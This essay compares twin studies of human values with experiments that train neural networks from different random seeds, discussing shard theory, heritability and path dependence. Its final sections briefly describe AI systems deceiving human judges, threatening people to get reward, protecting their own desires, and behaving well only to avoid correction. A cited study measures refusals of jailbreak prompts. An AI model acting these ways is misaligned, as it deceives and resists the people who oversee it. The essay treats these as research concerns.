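Researchers who study neural networks already borrow ideas from twin research. Li and colleagues called their first paper on bracket strings *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution). In their later paper, they defend looking for correlations across a population of networks by pointing out that geneticists do the same, for example when they link red hair to tolerance of painkillers. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate but represented images differently internally, and the researchers likened them to individual brains. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues,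 2026) uses "MZ twins", short for monozygotic twins, for two language models from the same pretraining run.

In *The heritability of human values*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller used behavior genetics to criticize shard theory, which AI alignment researchers proposed to explain how values grow out of simple inborn rewards.

Whether the comparison holds depends on what each pair shares. In the table, the two training runs differ only in their random seed.

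| | Twins raised together | Twins raised apart | Two supervised runs | Two reward-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning machinery | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Same | Same |
| Reward function | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | No reward, but the same training objective | Same |
| Starting state | Same genes, different fine wiring | Same genes, different fine wiring | Different random weights, or the same pretrained ones | Different random weights, or the same pretrained ones |
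| Experience | Much in common, then increasingly separate | Mostly separate | Same examples, usually in a different order | Each agent's own, depending on its actions |
| Culture or data | Same home and culture | Different homes, usually similar cultures | Same data | Same game or task |
| Later contact | Usually lifelong | Often some | None | None |

Two training runs that differ only in random seed most resemble identical twins raised together. The members of each pair share their learning machinery and most of their learning material, so their differences come mainly from chance and its consequences. Reward-trained agents are a better match than supervised networks because an agent, like a child, affects what it experiences next.

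Twins raised apart are more like two runs with the same reward function and different data. In CoinRun, for example, agents learned different goals from the same reward depending on where the coin was during training. *Causal Influence of Linguistic Learning on Perceptual and Conceptual Processing* describes an even closer parallel. The researchers generated 12 sets of random connections for a model of the brain, made three copies of each, and trained one copy with category words, one with proper names and one with no words. The three copies started out exactly alike, which human twins do not.

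### What counts as inheritance?

Chang and colleagues' experiment shows why it matters which pair we call twins. They used 25 collections of pretraining text, three pretraining seeds for each collection, and two seeds for the later safety training, which made 150 models with about a billion weights each. They then measured how often each model refused each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around its safety training. After correction for measurement error, two models' refusal rates correlated across prompts as follows:

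| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Text and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Text only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues call the first pair twins because, like human twins, "they share all they inherit". The name fits if pretraining is compared to evolution, which gives both twins the same kind of newborn brain. But models learn from human writing during pretraining, and people do that during their lives. If pretraining is compared to childhood instead, human twins raised together are closer to the second pair, two models that learned separately from the same text. The comparison to childhood seems better, although a newborn's brain has far more useful structure than random weights, so neither pair matches human twins exactly.

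### Putting twins and seeds on one scale

In The Conversation's *Twins show success at school is not just down to genes*, behavioral geneticists imagine cloning one child 30 times and sending all the clones to the same class. They expect 30 slightly different outcomes. But if we paired the clones at random, the correlation across pairs would be about 0, however small the differences were, because the clones in each pair would share nothing that they didn't also share with the other clones. A twin correlation depends on differences between families as well as within them, so randomly pairing 100 copies of BERT that differ only in random seed would also give a correlation of about 0.

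For networks, the equivalent of many families is many training setups, each with its own reward function or data, and at least two runs of each. By the reasoning that Jensen applied to separated twins, the correlation between two runs of one setup is the share of the variance that lies between setups:

correlation between runs = variance between setups / (variance between setups + variance between seeds)

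If reward functions and seeds each contribute a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the reward functions vary three times as widely, it is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The seeds have exactly the same effect in both cases:

| SD between reward functions | SD between seeds | Correlation | Average gap, same reward | Average gap, different rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
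| 1/3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 3.57 |

In the experiment on political opinions by Liu and colleagues, seeds produced a standard deviation of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that much variation, the correlation between two runs of the same training mixture would depend on how widely the mixtures' average scores were spread. It would be 0.98 if the averages were spread evenly over the whole scale, but 0.34 if they were spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55.

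We can infer little about the absolute size of chance effects from a correlation of 0.5 between human twins. The correlation means only that whatever differs between pairs of twins accounts for about as much of the variation as whatever differs within them. Human reward systems are similar, in that almost everyone dislikes pain and likes sweet food. A programmer, by contrast, can reward one agent for collecting coins and another for avoiding them. If inborn human rewards varied that much, identical twins could differ from each other as much as they do now and still have a correlation close to 1.

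Human reward systems vary somewhat. The Association for Psychological Science's *Genetic Variation Contributes to Individual Differences in Pleasure* describes a twin study in which genes partly explained differences in how people's brains responded when they expected money. But people have to learn what money is worth, so this response doesn't measure the inborn reward function alone. Genes can also affect values through intelligence, appearance or health, so we can't treat the variance in values between families as variance in reward functions.

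Psychologists have had the same problem with laboratory tests. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* why tasks that produce a strong effect in nearly everyone are often poor measures of how people differ. Researchers chose these tasks because people respond to them similarly, and when people barely differ, even small errors change their ranking. *Are we capturing individual differences?* adds that reliability depends on the sample of people as well as the test.

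### The same models can give two different answers

Chang and colleagues also measured how often each model failed to refuse, averaged over all the prompts, and their results include something close to a twin correlation. The averages for the 25 collections of text had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model typically differed from its collection's average by 3.44 points. The two contributions are nearly equal, as in the worked example. After adjusting for errors by the program that judged the answers, the researchers attributed 49 percent of the variance to the text, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the seed for safety training. Two models that shared only their text would therefore correlate at about 0.49.

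The figure would have been lower if the collections of text had been more alike, and with only 25 collections its plausible range is 0.12 to 0.70. It therefore does not establish that chance matters as much in these models as in human attitudes.

The correlations across prompts (0.984, 0.811 and 0.779) are not on the twin scale at all, because models that share neither text nor a pretraining run already score 0.779. Most of this agreement comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model. Any two people's answers to a long list of moral questions would correlate for a similar reason, since nearly everyone prefers kindness to cruelty. To remove this common part, we can rescale the correlation so that unrelated pairs score 0:

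rescaled correlation = (r − r for unrelated pairs) / (1 − r for unrelated pairs)

This gives 0.14 for models that share only their text and 0.93 for models that share a pretraining run. The text therefore accounted for about half of the variation in how often the models refused but only about a seventh of the variation in which prompts they refused.

Human values may also split this way, though along a different line. According to *Heritability*, the shared environment strongly influences which party Americans identify with and which religion people belong to, but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. So a single correlation can't measure how alike two people or two networks are in general.

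### Differences at the start and along the way

A newborn's brain already has some built-in structure. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes a model in which a small "genomic" network generates the connections of a much larger one, which performs well without any training. Animals' inborn abilities may arise in a similar way. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Steve Byrnes argues that the cortex is random only locally and that its large-scale wiring is mostly or entirely innate. Byrnes adds that an untrained image network has built-in structure too, because its designers decide which layers connect and make it treat neighboring pixels as related. The brain has more built-in structure, though, which probably makes newborn twins more alike than two networks with random weights.

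Sharing a starting state may make two training runs only slightly more alike. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more with its original seed, so all three runs had the same starting weights and saw the same text in the same order. Only the hardware, software and tiny rounding differences could vary. Models from these runs correlated at 0.844 across prompts, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Most of what made a run distinctive apparently arose during training. The test covered only one seed, but it suggests that even twins born with identical brains could come to differ.

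Noise also continues throughout an animal's life. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) describes rats that could wait for a large reward or leave early for a small one. The same rat's waiting time varied greatly from trial to trial, which Mazzucato attributes to noise in loops between brain areas. A trained network has fixed weights and gives the same answer to the same input every time, unless its program picks answers partly at random. A person can also learn from the experience that a random choice leads to. Twins therefore have a source of divergence that a network loses when its training ends.

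### Lifelong learning, choice and contact

Most seed experiments test networks after training has stopped, but people keep learning throughout their lives. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that adults settle into whatever their inborn rewards favor in their adult surroundings, even if they learned something else as children. Accents and some childhood phobias are exceptions. If Byrnes is right, the effects of many early accidents should fade, and a test at the end of a short training run could exaggerate how much of them lasts.

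People also choose their surroundings, which can have the opposite effect. In Vermont Public's *How can identical twins turn out so different* (2013), Eric Turkheimer imagines a twin who becomes slightly more outgoing by chance and then makes outgoing friends, who make her more outgoing still. A maze agent can't leave the maze or find other agents that also prefer yellow gems.

Both processes could operate in the same person. A woman who joins a strict church by chance may leave because she dislikes it, or may come to like it because all her friends are there. Seed experiments in simple games give little idea of which is more common.

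The comparison is also difficult because twins raised together usually continue to influence each other, while two training runs do not affect each other. Separated twins resemble the runs more closely in this respect, but they grow up in different surroundings, whereas runs that differ only in seed share the same training data.

### Tests chosen to reveal disagreement

Seed studies often use tests on which the researchers expect runs to disagree. The bracket strings and the sentences with swapped subjects and objects are good for detecting different rules, but they give little evidence of how often two networks would differ on ordinary tasks.

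*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports results without such a selection. The researchers trained language models with three seeds and tested their grammar in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020 and was at most 0.160 in nine out of ten cases. The scale compresses differences between models that are close to guessing, so it understates some disagreement, but most results did not depend much on the seed.

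Designers of attitude surveys also select their questions. They tend to leave out questions that everyone answers alike, because those can't show who is more conservative. But they choose questions that divide the population, not ones that divide identical twins, so comparing the bracket networks directly with twins' survey answers would exaggerate the role of chance in networks.

Ordinary tests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss disagreements on unusual inputs. A contributor to the discussion of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* points out that it is very hard to prove two models equivalent on nearly all inputs.

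### What a matched study would look like

A matched study would train agents or language models with many reward functions, using several seeds for each, and give them and human twins the same questionnaire or set of choices. It would need far more reward functions than most seed studies use. If the true correlation between runs that share a reward function is 0.5, an experiment with 25 reward functions and two runs of each could plausibly estimate it anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.75. With 200 reward functions, the range narrows to about 0.39 to 0.60.

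*Model Zoos* (2022) offers a template for experiments. It describes networks trained on a grid of settings, with ten seeds at each setting, and a separate group of 1,000 networks trained with a single setting. The grid is suitable for estimating a correlation, and the group of 1,000 for finding rare outcomes. One version of the grid used the same ten seeds at every setting. Repeating this with many reward functions in place of settings would show whether certain starting weights favor a behavior whatever the reward.

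The researchers would also have to run some combinations of reward function and seed more than once. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) crossed three settings with three seeds but ran each combination only once, so its analysis could not separate random error from differences in the seeds' effects across settings. Those differences matter because an average can hide them. If seeds produced no variation under half of the reward functions and a standard deviation of 1.41 under the other half, the average variance would still be 1, and the worked example would still give 0.5.

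A second part of the study would keep each reward function but change the data, to imitate twins raised apart. The researchers could train one copy of a model mostly on news and another mostly on fiction, and then train both with the same reward.

Choosing the reward functions would be the hardest part, because they have no natural population to sample from. *A neural network walks into a lab* suggests imitating differences between people by varying how strongly a network favors exploring over exploiting what it already knows. Mild variations like this probably resemble the differences among people more closely than a choice between rewarding coins and rewarding crashes does. Researchers could use both a narrow and a wide range of reward functions and report the average gap between seeds alongside each correlation. A gap of half a point on a seven-point question means the same thing whichever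 other reward functions are in the study.

The questions should cover both what someone values and how strongly, and some should ask for choices with consequences, such as dividing money with a stranger. Language models should see each question with its options in both orders, because changing the order can reverse their apparent politics. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* is a precedent for testing people and networks alike, since it gave both the same amount of training and then the same kind of two-choice test.

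Researchers should also agree in advance on how to measure similarity. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared pairs of image networks with a pair of monkeys and found that the networks were not significantly more alike than the monkeys. Earlier studies that counted shared errors had found that networks were much more alike than people are.

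Researchers need to measure reliability in both groups because it differs so much between tests. In Jordan's experiment, nearly all of the variation in accuracy between seeds was measurement error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation from training was about twice as large as the error from using a limited set of test questions. Chang and colleagues estimated reliability by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. Researchers could do the same with people by comparing two halves of a questionnaire answered on the same day. A retest a month later would be less comparable, since only the people could have changed their minds.

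Chang and colleagues' experiment is the closest existing study to this design, but it varied the text instead of the reward, measured refusals instead of values, and included no people. Doing the full study with large models would take a great deal of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project that used about 15,000 hours of computing on one high-end chip for each pretraining run of a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, two runs for each of 200 reward functions would take about 6 million hours.

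A study with less compute could pretrain a few models, rather than one, and apply all the reward functions to each. It would still capture some of the effect of chance in pretraining.

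## Arguments about whether a fixed reward function determines values

Nobody has run such a study, so people who disagree about whether a fixed reward function determines values have to rely on existing evidence. Two of the main arguments use the same twin data but seem to reach opposite conclusions. One is based on how much identical twins differ, and the other on how alike they are even when they grow up apart.

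### The argument from difference

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Identical twins share an inborn reward function.
2. They live in comparable environments.
3. They reliably differ in their values.
4. Therefore, a reward function and a type of environment do not together determine values.

The conclusion is only that knowing the reward function and the general kind of surroundings isn't enough to work out the resulting values. AI developers usually know only this much, because they write the reward function and choose the tasks but can't foresee everything an agent will experience. Rewards may still matter a great deal, and a reward function combined with every detail of a person's life might determine that person's values completely.

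The premise that identical twins share a reward function may be false, because developmental noise could give them slightly different reward circuits. Byrnes also points out that the inborn reward function changes as the body matures. For example, sex drive rises at puberty, so twins who reach puberty at different times may have different reward functions for a while.

If such differences are large, the argument fails. Suppose the strength of people's inborn response to authority determined exactly how much they valued obedience. If developmental noise reduced the correlation between twins' responses to 0.6, the value they placed on obedience would also correlate at 0.6, even though the reward function fully determined it. Researchers could test for this by measuring how infant twins react to sweetness, touch or strangers and checking whether differences within pairs predict differences in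 their values decades later.

This objection doesn't apply to the maze agents, which went to different objects even though they had exactly the same reward function. However, many of them may have differed mainly in what they could detect.

Whether twins live in comparable environments depends on how finely we divide environments into types. Twins who share a home, a school and a church still have different friends. If having different friends puts them in different types of environment, the premise that their environments are comparable is false for most twins. If only broad features such as country, decade and social class count, the premise is usually true, and the argument concludes that those features and a reward function together don't determine a person's values.

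### Do twins disagree about what matters most?

Twins who vote for different parties may still want similar things. In *Heritability*, Byrnes suggests that Americans often pick a party based on the local culture of their childhood, much as they would pick a sports team, and then find a place within it that suits them. Both parties have room for many temperaments, so twins raised apart could join opposing parties and each end up in the wing that cares most about order and tradition.

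Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "values". Byrnes complains that other writers use it for what he would call desires. A person may like a brand of chocolate, a certain river, a neighbor and thousands of other things. Nobody has a separate gene for each of these, though genes that affect taste or the sense of beauty may contribute to some. If values include all such likings, twins differ in many of them. If values include only a few basic concerns, such as safety, status and other people's welfare, twins may be more alike than attitude surveys suggest.

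This objection weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. The traditionalism scale in the Minnesota study measured general outlook rather than opinions on current issues, and the scores of twins raised apart correlated at only about 0.6, even after correction for measurement error. Anyone who believes that the twins agree at a deeper level needs to specify the shared concern in advance and explain how to measure it. Otherwise, they could describe any disagreement as two expressions of the same concern.

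### The argument from similarity

In the Minnesota study, identical twins raised apart were about as alike in religiosity and traditionalism as those raised together. If upbringing had a large effect, the twins who shared a home should have been clearly more alike. Inborn factors therefore seem to outweigh upbringing. Byrnes thinks inherited differences in reward functions are a major reason adults' personalities and preferences are heritable.

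But twins share more than a reward function, because their genes also affect how quickly they learn, what they are good at and how they look. *Heritability* quotes an example that Eric Turkheimer credits to the sociologist Christopher Jencks. In a society that despised red hair, families would neglect red-haired children and schools would discriminate against them. Those children might then have low IQ scores, and genes for red hair would look like genes for low IQ. The same could happen with values. Two red-haired twins raised in different towns of that society might both come to distrust authority, even if their inborn rewards were typical.

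A reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* gives a more realistic example. People whose genes make them small and weak have more to fear from aggressive people and dangerous activities, so they may learn to be more anxious. Their anxiety would come partly from an ordinary reward function that responds to pain and partly from a body that is easier to hurt.

Neural networks also have built-in features besides reward that affect what they learn. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines neural networks' inductive biases as "the factors other than the data that influence the solutions they discover". These include a network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its units and layers, and its starting weights. In the bracket experiments, networks with only one layer never learned the nesting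 rule, although they had the same training objective as the others. If separated twins resemble networks with the same architecture as well as the same reward, their similarity can't show how much the reward contributed.

Researchers can sometimes rule out one of these other routes, such as intelligence in the case of conservatism. But nobody has ruled out all of them, and a shared way of learning would be especially hard to distinguish from a shared reward function.

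The comparison with upbringing also applies only to the kinds of homes that the studies covered. Byrnes limits his claims about parenting to common middle-class practices and thinks that severe abuse or neglect could have lasting effects. A new technology or parenting style could also have effects that no existing twin study would detect.

Values can change greatly outside that range, as the history of slavery shows. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, points out that until the 18th century almost nobody objected to slavery, even though many people saw slaves suffer every day. Human genes have changed little since then, so inborn rewards presumably have changed little too. Identical twins born in 1700 might both have accepted slavery, and the same twins born in 2000 would both have condemned it. Their values would depend on when they were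 born, even though the twins would match each other in either century.

The arguments from difference and similarity are therefore compatible. If identical twins' values correlate at 0.5, genes have some influence on those values, but genes and a broadly similar culture together don't determine them.

### Byrnes: people settle into what suits them

Byrnes believes both that genes predict personality much better than parenting does and that people acquire their goals through reinforcement learning during their lives. Many people find these beliefs contradictory. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he argues that they appear to conflict only if one assumes that parents control a child's rewards and that children stop learning when they grow up.

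Parents can't see what a child is thinking, so they can praise or punish only the behavior they notice, perhaps a few times a day, and the child may not enjoy the praise. But if the child finds defiant thoughts rewarding, the brain can reward each one immediately. Byrnes imagines this happening 3,000 times a day.

Adults also keep learning. They try out many ways of living, at least briefly, as they move, change jobs, fall in love and meet new people. Byrnes thinks they gradually discover the ones that suit their inborn rewards, including some they didn't encounter as children. As evidence, he cites the fading effects of parenting and rapid cultural changes, such as Americans' acceptance of gay marriage.

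Byrnes makes a similar point about Pavlov's conditioning experiments. A mouse may come to like a smell because it usually precedes food, but it soon unlearns the association if food stops following the smell. Its likes and dislikes therefore depend mostly on its inborn rewards and its present surroundings, not on what happened when it was young.

Some things are too obscure for people to discover by themselves. Byrnes's example in *Heritability* is the small town of Churubusco, Indiana. A child who grows up there is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because most other people have never heard of it. By contrast, nearly all adults have tried being dishonest or vain at some point in their about 200,000 hours of experience. If this is right, chance circumstances in childhood should have little lasting effect on whether people enjoy dominating others, but more effect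 on whether they join a religion that is rare in their country.

Byrnes thinks an agent's goals depend on its training environment as well as its reward function. In the discussion of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a reader wrote that a good reward function could no more guarantee a well-behaved AI than gene editing could guarantee another Nelson Mandela. Byrnes agreed that environment matters, but replied that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities even when they grow up in different towns in the same country. He would expect quite different goals, however, from an identical twin of Mandela who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an indigenous people of the Amazon.

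In the same exchange, Byrnes wrote that nobody in a child's environment can permanently shape the child's values to any measurable extent. This claim is too strong for political and religious attitudes, since the adoption study of children over 30 found that parents still influenced these attitudes in ways that did not depend on genes. Cultural change shows that adults can learn new attitudes, but not that two people with the same reward function will end up with the same ones. A reader of the 2023 essay objected that early choices could still matter, because there are so many ways to live that reaching the most rewarding one could take more than a lifetime.

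### Turner and Pope: values come from the history of reinforcement

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, the AI alignment researchers who developed shard theory, share many of Byrnes's assumptions about the brain but put more emphasis on which experiences the brain has rewarded. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the joker's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. The joker then becomes more likely to think of telling jokes, or of seeing the friend, in similar situations.

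Turner and Pope call a learned influence of this kind a shard. Each shard is active only in certain contexts, and a person's values are all of their shards together. On this theory, identical twins could develop different values from the same inborn pleasure in smiles. If one twin's early jokes succeed and the other makes friends through football, their brains will strengthen different thoughts.

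In *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell nonetheless describes the theory as a research program for explaining systematic relationships between the reinforcement a learner receives and the values it acquires, in both people and AI systems.

Turner also argues that the genome cannot directly specify values that involve learned concepts. Evolution could have produced a circuit that responds to cute faces, because signals from the eye reach the brain by predictable routes. But people have to learn what death is, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from one brain to another, so genes could not directly connect those neurons to a circuit for fear.

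Genes might still have direct access to a concept if it formed in roughly the same place in every brain. Turner replies that people blind from birth use parts of their brains very differently from sighted people, yet they also care about others. In August 2022, he put the chance that genes have direct access to several such concepts at about 3 percent.

Turner's argument rules out a ready-made concept of "mother", but genes could still guide learning toward that concept. In imprinting, for example, a newly hatched bird learns to follow its mother. A simple inborn mechanism can be enough to pick out roughly the right object at the right age, and the bird then learns to recognize its own mother.

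If values come from past rewards, people need not value reward itself. Most people would probably refuse to have electrodes implanted in their brains' reward centers, even if they expected intense pleasure. Shard theory's explanation is that by the time people hear about the electrodes, they already care about their families and their work, and the electrodes would do nothing for either. The refusal is good evidence against the idea that people simply maximize future reward. It doesn't favor shard theory over Byrnes's view, because Byrnes also thinks that people act on how appealing a plan feels now, not on how much reward it would bring later.

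### Miller's objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits, most of them behavioral, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 0.40. He also lists evidence of genetic influence on moral, religious and economic values.

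The heritability of many traits rises as people grow older. Miller argues that it would fall if genes only set up a few simple rewards and experience did the rest. Some inherited differences, such as those in mate preferences or parenting, do not appear until puberty or parenthood.

Miller also rejects the argument that the genome cannot specify learned concepts. Genes build hearts and immune systems without containing a picture of the finished organ. Similarly, they can build a brain that learns to avoid death in normal surroundings without a way to locate the idea of death in the adult brain. For example, some jumping spiders have extra backward-facing eyes that detect predators.

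Pope was surprised by the criticism, since his own rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variance in values. Shard theory doesn't require everyone to have the same reward circuits. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selection, which suggests that the original foxes already had inherited differences in their reward circuits. Pope added that the reward system acts throughout life. An untrained artificial agent behaves at random, and its reward function affects its behavior more and more as training continues. Heritability could rise with age for the same reason.

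Byrnes imagined a person, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears these ideas, so she can't adopt them as a child. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is likely to come across them and find that they suit her. Her genes would then affect her politics more at 40 than at 10.

Turner pointed out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution is very unlikely to have built in algebra. Genes might instead affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. Inherited differences in values could come from such general differences in learning, as well as from differences in reward.

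Pope's argument about the size of the genome is weaker. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Pope concluded that people must learn most of what their brains contain. One reader objected that a short program can produce a long output. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, though not a million arbitrary digits. The genome is therefore too small to specify every connection in the brain separately, but it could still produce a large amount of inborn structure by repeating simple rules.

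Overall, the replies answer the objection from heritability, because Miller showed that genes affect values, while shard theory is mainly about how they do so. But heritability doesn't support shard theory either, because the theory doesn't predict a particular level of heritability. Pope said only that the theory probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

The two sides disagreed less about the fear of death than it first appeared. Turner accepted that evolution has made people likely to be afraid when death seems near. He denied only that genes specify a circuit that is active when, and only when, someone thinks about death.

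### Hebbar and Hubinger: path dependence in machine learning

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger discuss how sensitive a neural network's behavior is to the details of its training.

Suppose a network can learn either feature A or feature B early in training. A makes it easier to learn C, B makes it easier to learn D, and the network can't have both C and D. A small early change that favors A will then determine which of the two it learns. But if the network later learns a better feature, E, that replaces either one, the early change no longer matters. Similarly, one child may add by counting on her fingers and another by memorizing sums, but both may use the same method once they learn written addition.

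Hebbar and Hubinger were "mostly agnostic" about which pattern is more common. They distinguished consistency over time (how well the finished model can be predicted from a half-trained one) from consistency between training runs. They suspected that path dependence makes a model more consistent over time but makes runs less consistent with one another, though they left open whether the two kinds of consistency are related this way.

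Experiments that compare random seeds mainly measure consistency between runs. In a discussion of path dependence, one commenter pointed out that nearly every seed could lead to the same result while a small deliberate change in training led to a different one. CoinRun seems to be an example, since the agents learned the same wrong goal whatever their seed, but adding a few training levels with the coin in other places largely corrected it.

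Other evidence is mixed. One reader noted that language models of many sizes suddenly develop circuits for continuing repeated patterns at about the same point in training, which suggests low path dependence. Another cited research in which earlier training left networks less able to learn from new data, which suggests high path dependence.

*Same features, different encodings*, presented at a physics conference in 2025, compared two training paths on three simple tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits. On one path, networks improved on training examples and new examples together. On the other, they learned to handle new examples only after a long period of overtraining, a pattern called grokking. The networks learned the same features but encoded them differently, so the training path can affect a network's internal workings without changing what it learns to recognize.

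### Why heritability near 0.5 fits every view

Three imaginary populations show why a twin correlation of 0.5 can't settle whether a fixed reward function determines values. In each, people differ in how much they value obedience, and the homes they grow up in don't affect this.

| Why people's values differ | Share of variance from reward functions | Identical-twin correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only, which vary half because of genes and half because of developmental noise | 100 percent | 0.5 |
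| Reward functions, which vary only because of genes, and accidents of experience, in equal parts | 50 percent | 0.5 |
| Inherited looks, abilities and learning rates, and accidents of experience, in equal parts | 0 percent | 0.5 |

In the top row, a person's reward function completely determines how much they value obedience. In the bottom row, everyone has the same reward function, so it explains none of the differences between people, although it may still be essential to how they learn. Heritability is 0.5 in all three populations, so Byrnes, Turner, Pope and Miller can all accept that figure, as could someone who believes human values are highly path dependent.

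### Predictions that could separate the views

If people gradually settle into what suits their inborn rewards, identical twins in similar adult surroundings should become more alike as the effects of early accidents fade. If values are strongly path dependent, the twins' differences should last or grow.

Heritability can rise without twins becoming more alike. In the study of male twins' religiousness, the genetic share of the variation rose between adolescence and adulthood, but the identical twins became slightly less alike because the influence of the shared home faded faster than the influence of genes grew. In the German study, the oldest twins were the most alike in authoritarianism, but they may have influenced each other.

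Separated twins would provide a better test, especially if researchers questioned the same pairs every ten years. The researchers would have to measure reliability each time, because twins would seem to converge if they merely answered more consistently as they aged. Partial convergence would also be hard to interpret, because the remaining differences could come from developmental noise in the twins' reward circuits or from experiences that neither had outgrown.

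Studying twins after they move to a new place could distinguish these views faster. Suppose one twin grows up in a strict religious town and the other in a secular city, and both settle in the same city at 30. Byrnes's view implies that most of the difference in their values should disappear over the following years, while strong path dependence implies that much of it should remain. Shard theory seems to allow either result, depending on whether life in the city weakens the religious twin's old habits of thought or leads that twin to join a church that reinforces them.

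Turner and Miller disagree more about mechanisms than about age. If Turner is right, genes should influence abstract values through the senses, bodily feelings and general learning abilities. Suppose inherited differences in disgust affected people's moral attitudes entirely through smell. The genes involved should then have no such effect in people born without a sense of smell. If the effect were just as strong in those people, the genes would have to influence values by some other route, perhaps a more specialized one of the kind Miller has in mind.

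Networks are easier to test because researchers can save copies throughout training. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine an agent that ends up with the wrong goal half the time. If researchers could pause training early and predict which goal the agent would have at the end, its goals would be path dependent in the sense that matters most for safety checks.

### What each view implies for AI design

Byrnes gives the reward function priority over the training environment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. He thinks no training environment could make up for a sufficiently bad reward function, and that every reward function published so far would be that bad for AGI. He thinks even a good one would need a suitable training environment, but he expects AGI to keep learning in the real world after its release, when its developers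 can no longer control what it experiences.

Byrnes would not feel safe even if a reward function fully determined an AI's values, because the more closely an AI's desires match its reward function, the more it will exploit any mistakes in that function. If positive feedback from people counts as reward, for example, the AI could threaten people to get it.

Developers could try to prevent this by no longer updating the AI's desires after a certain point, while letting it keep learning facts. But the AI would then keep whatever desires it had at that point, which Byrnes notes might depend on its training environment "and perhaps even random seed". An AI might also protect its desires by itself, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them.

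Byrnes thinks path dependence is the smaller danger of stopping early. The larger danger is that an AI's idea of, say, human flourishing may not extend sensibly to situations unlike any it has encountered. He offers no solution to the dilemma.

Shard theory places more emphasis on the training environment, because the same reward can strengthen different thoughts in different situations. Turner suggests identifying which rewarded experiences would produce good values in an AI, as some human experiences evidently do in people. One reader objected that training can also reward deception. In a well-known experiment, human judges approved of a simulated robot that only appeared to be holding an object, because it had learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. Byrnes added that developers should ideally reward an AI for doing the right thing for the right reasons, which would require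 knowing what it was thinking.

Miller is more concerned with whose values an AI should follow. He suggests that AI systems could predict what a person wants from their genome and their relatives' values, and thinks that one identical twin's values might be highly predictive of the other's. At a correlation of 0.5, the twin's values would help only a little, because the typical prediction error would still be √(1 − 0.5²), or 87 percent, of what it would be without them. Asking the person directly would usually work better.

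Hebbar and Hubinger argue that the right strategy depends on how path dependent training is. If it is highly path dependent, developers can check a model halfway through training, when it is simpler, and expect the results to remain valid. Early corrections are also more likely to last. But another laboratory that follows nearly the same recipe may get a model with different goals, so a successful check on one model is weak evidence about the next. Developers would have to copy the recipe very precisely or check each finished model.

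If path dependence is low, models trained in similar ways should behave similarly, so developers can learn more about the others by thoroughly checking one finished model. Checks halfway through training become less useful, because later training may replace whatever developers found. A fault in the training process would also tend to appear in every model.

One reader of their essay suggested that path dependence is partly a design choice, because it probably varies between training methods. Developers could look for methods in which goals form early and persist if they want reliable early checks, or for methods in which the effects of early accidents fade if they want consistent results across laboratories.

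Checks on finished models can also fail because a model that understood its training might behave well only to avoid correction. Its behavior would then be almost impossible to distinguish from that of a model with good goals. Hubinger has argued that training tends to favor such deceptive models whether path dependence is high or low. If he is right, developers would have to examine a finished model's internal workings as well as its behavior.
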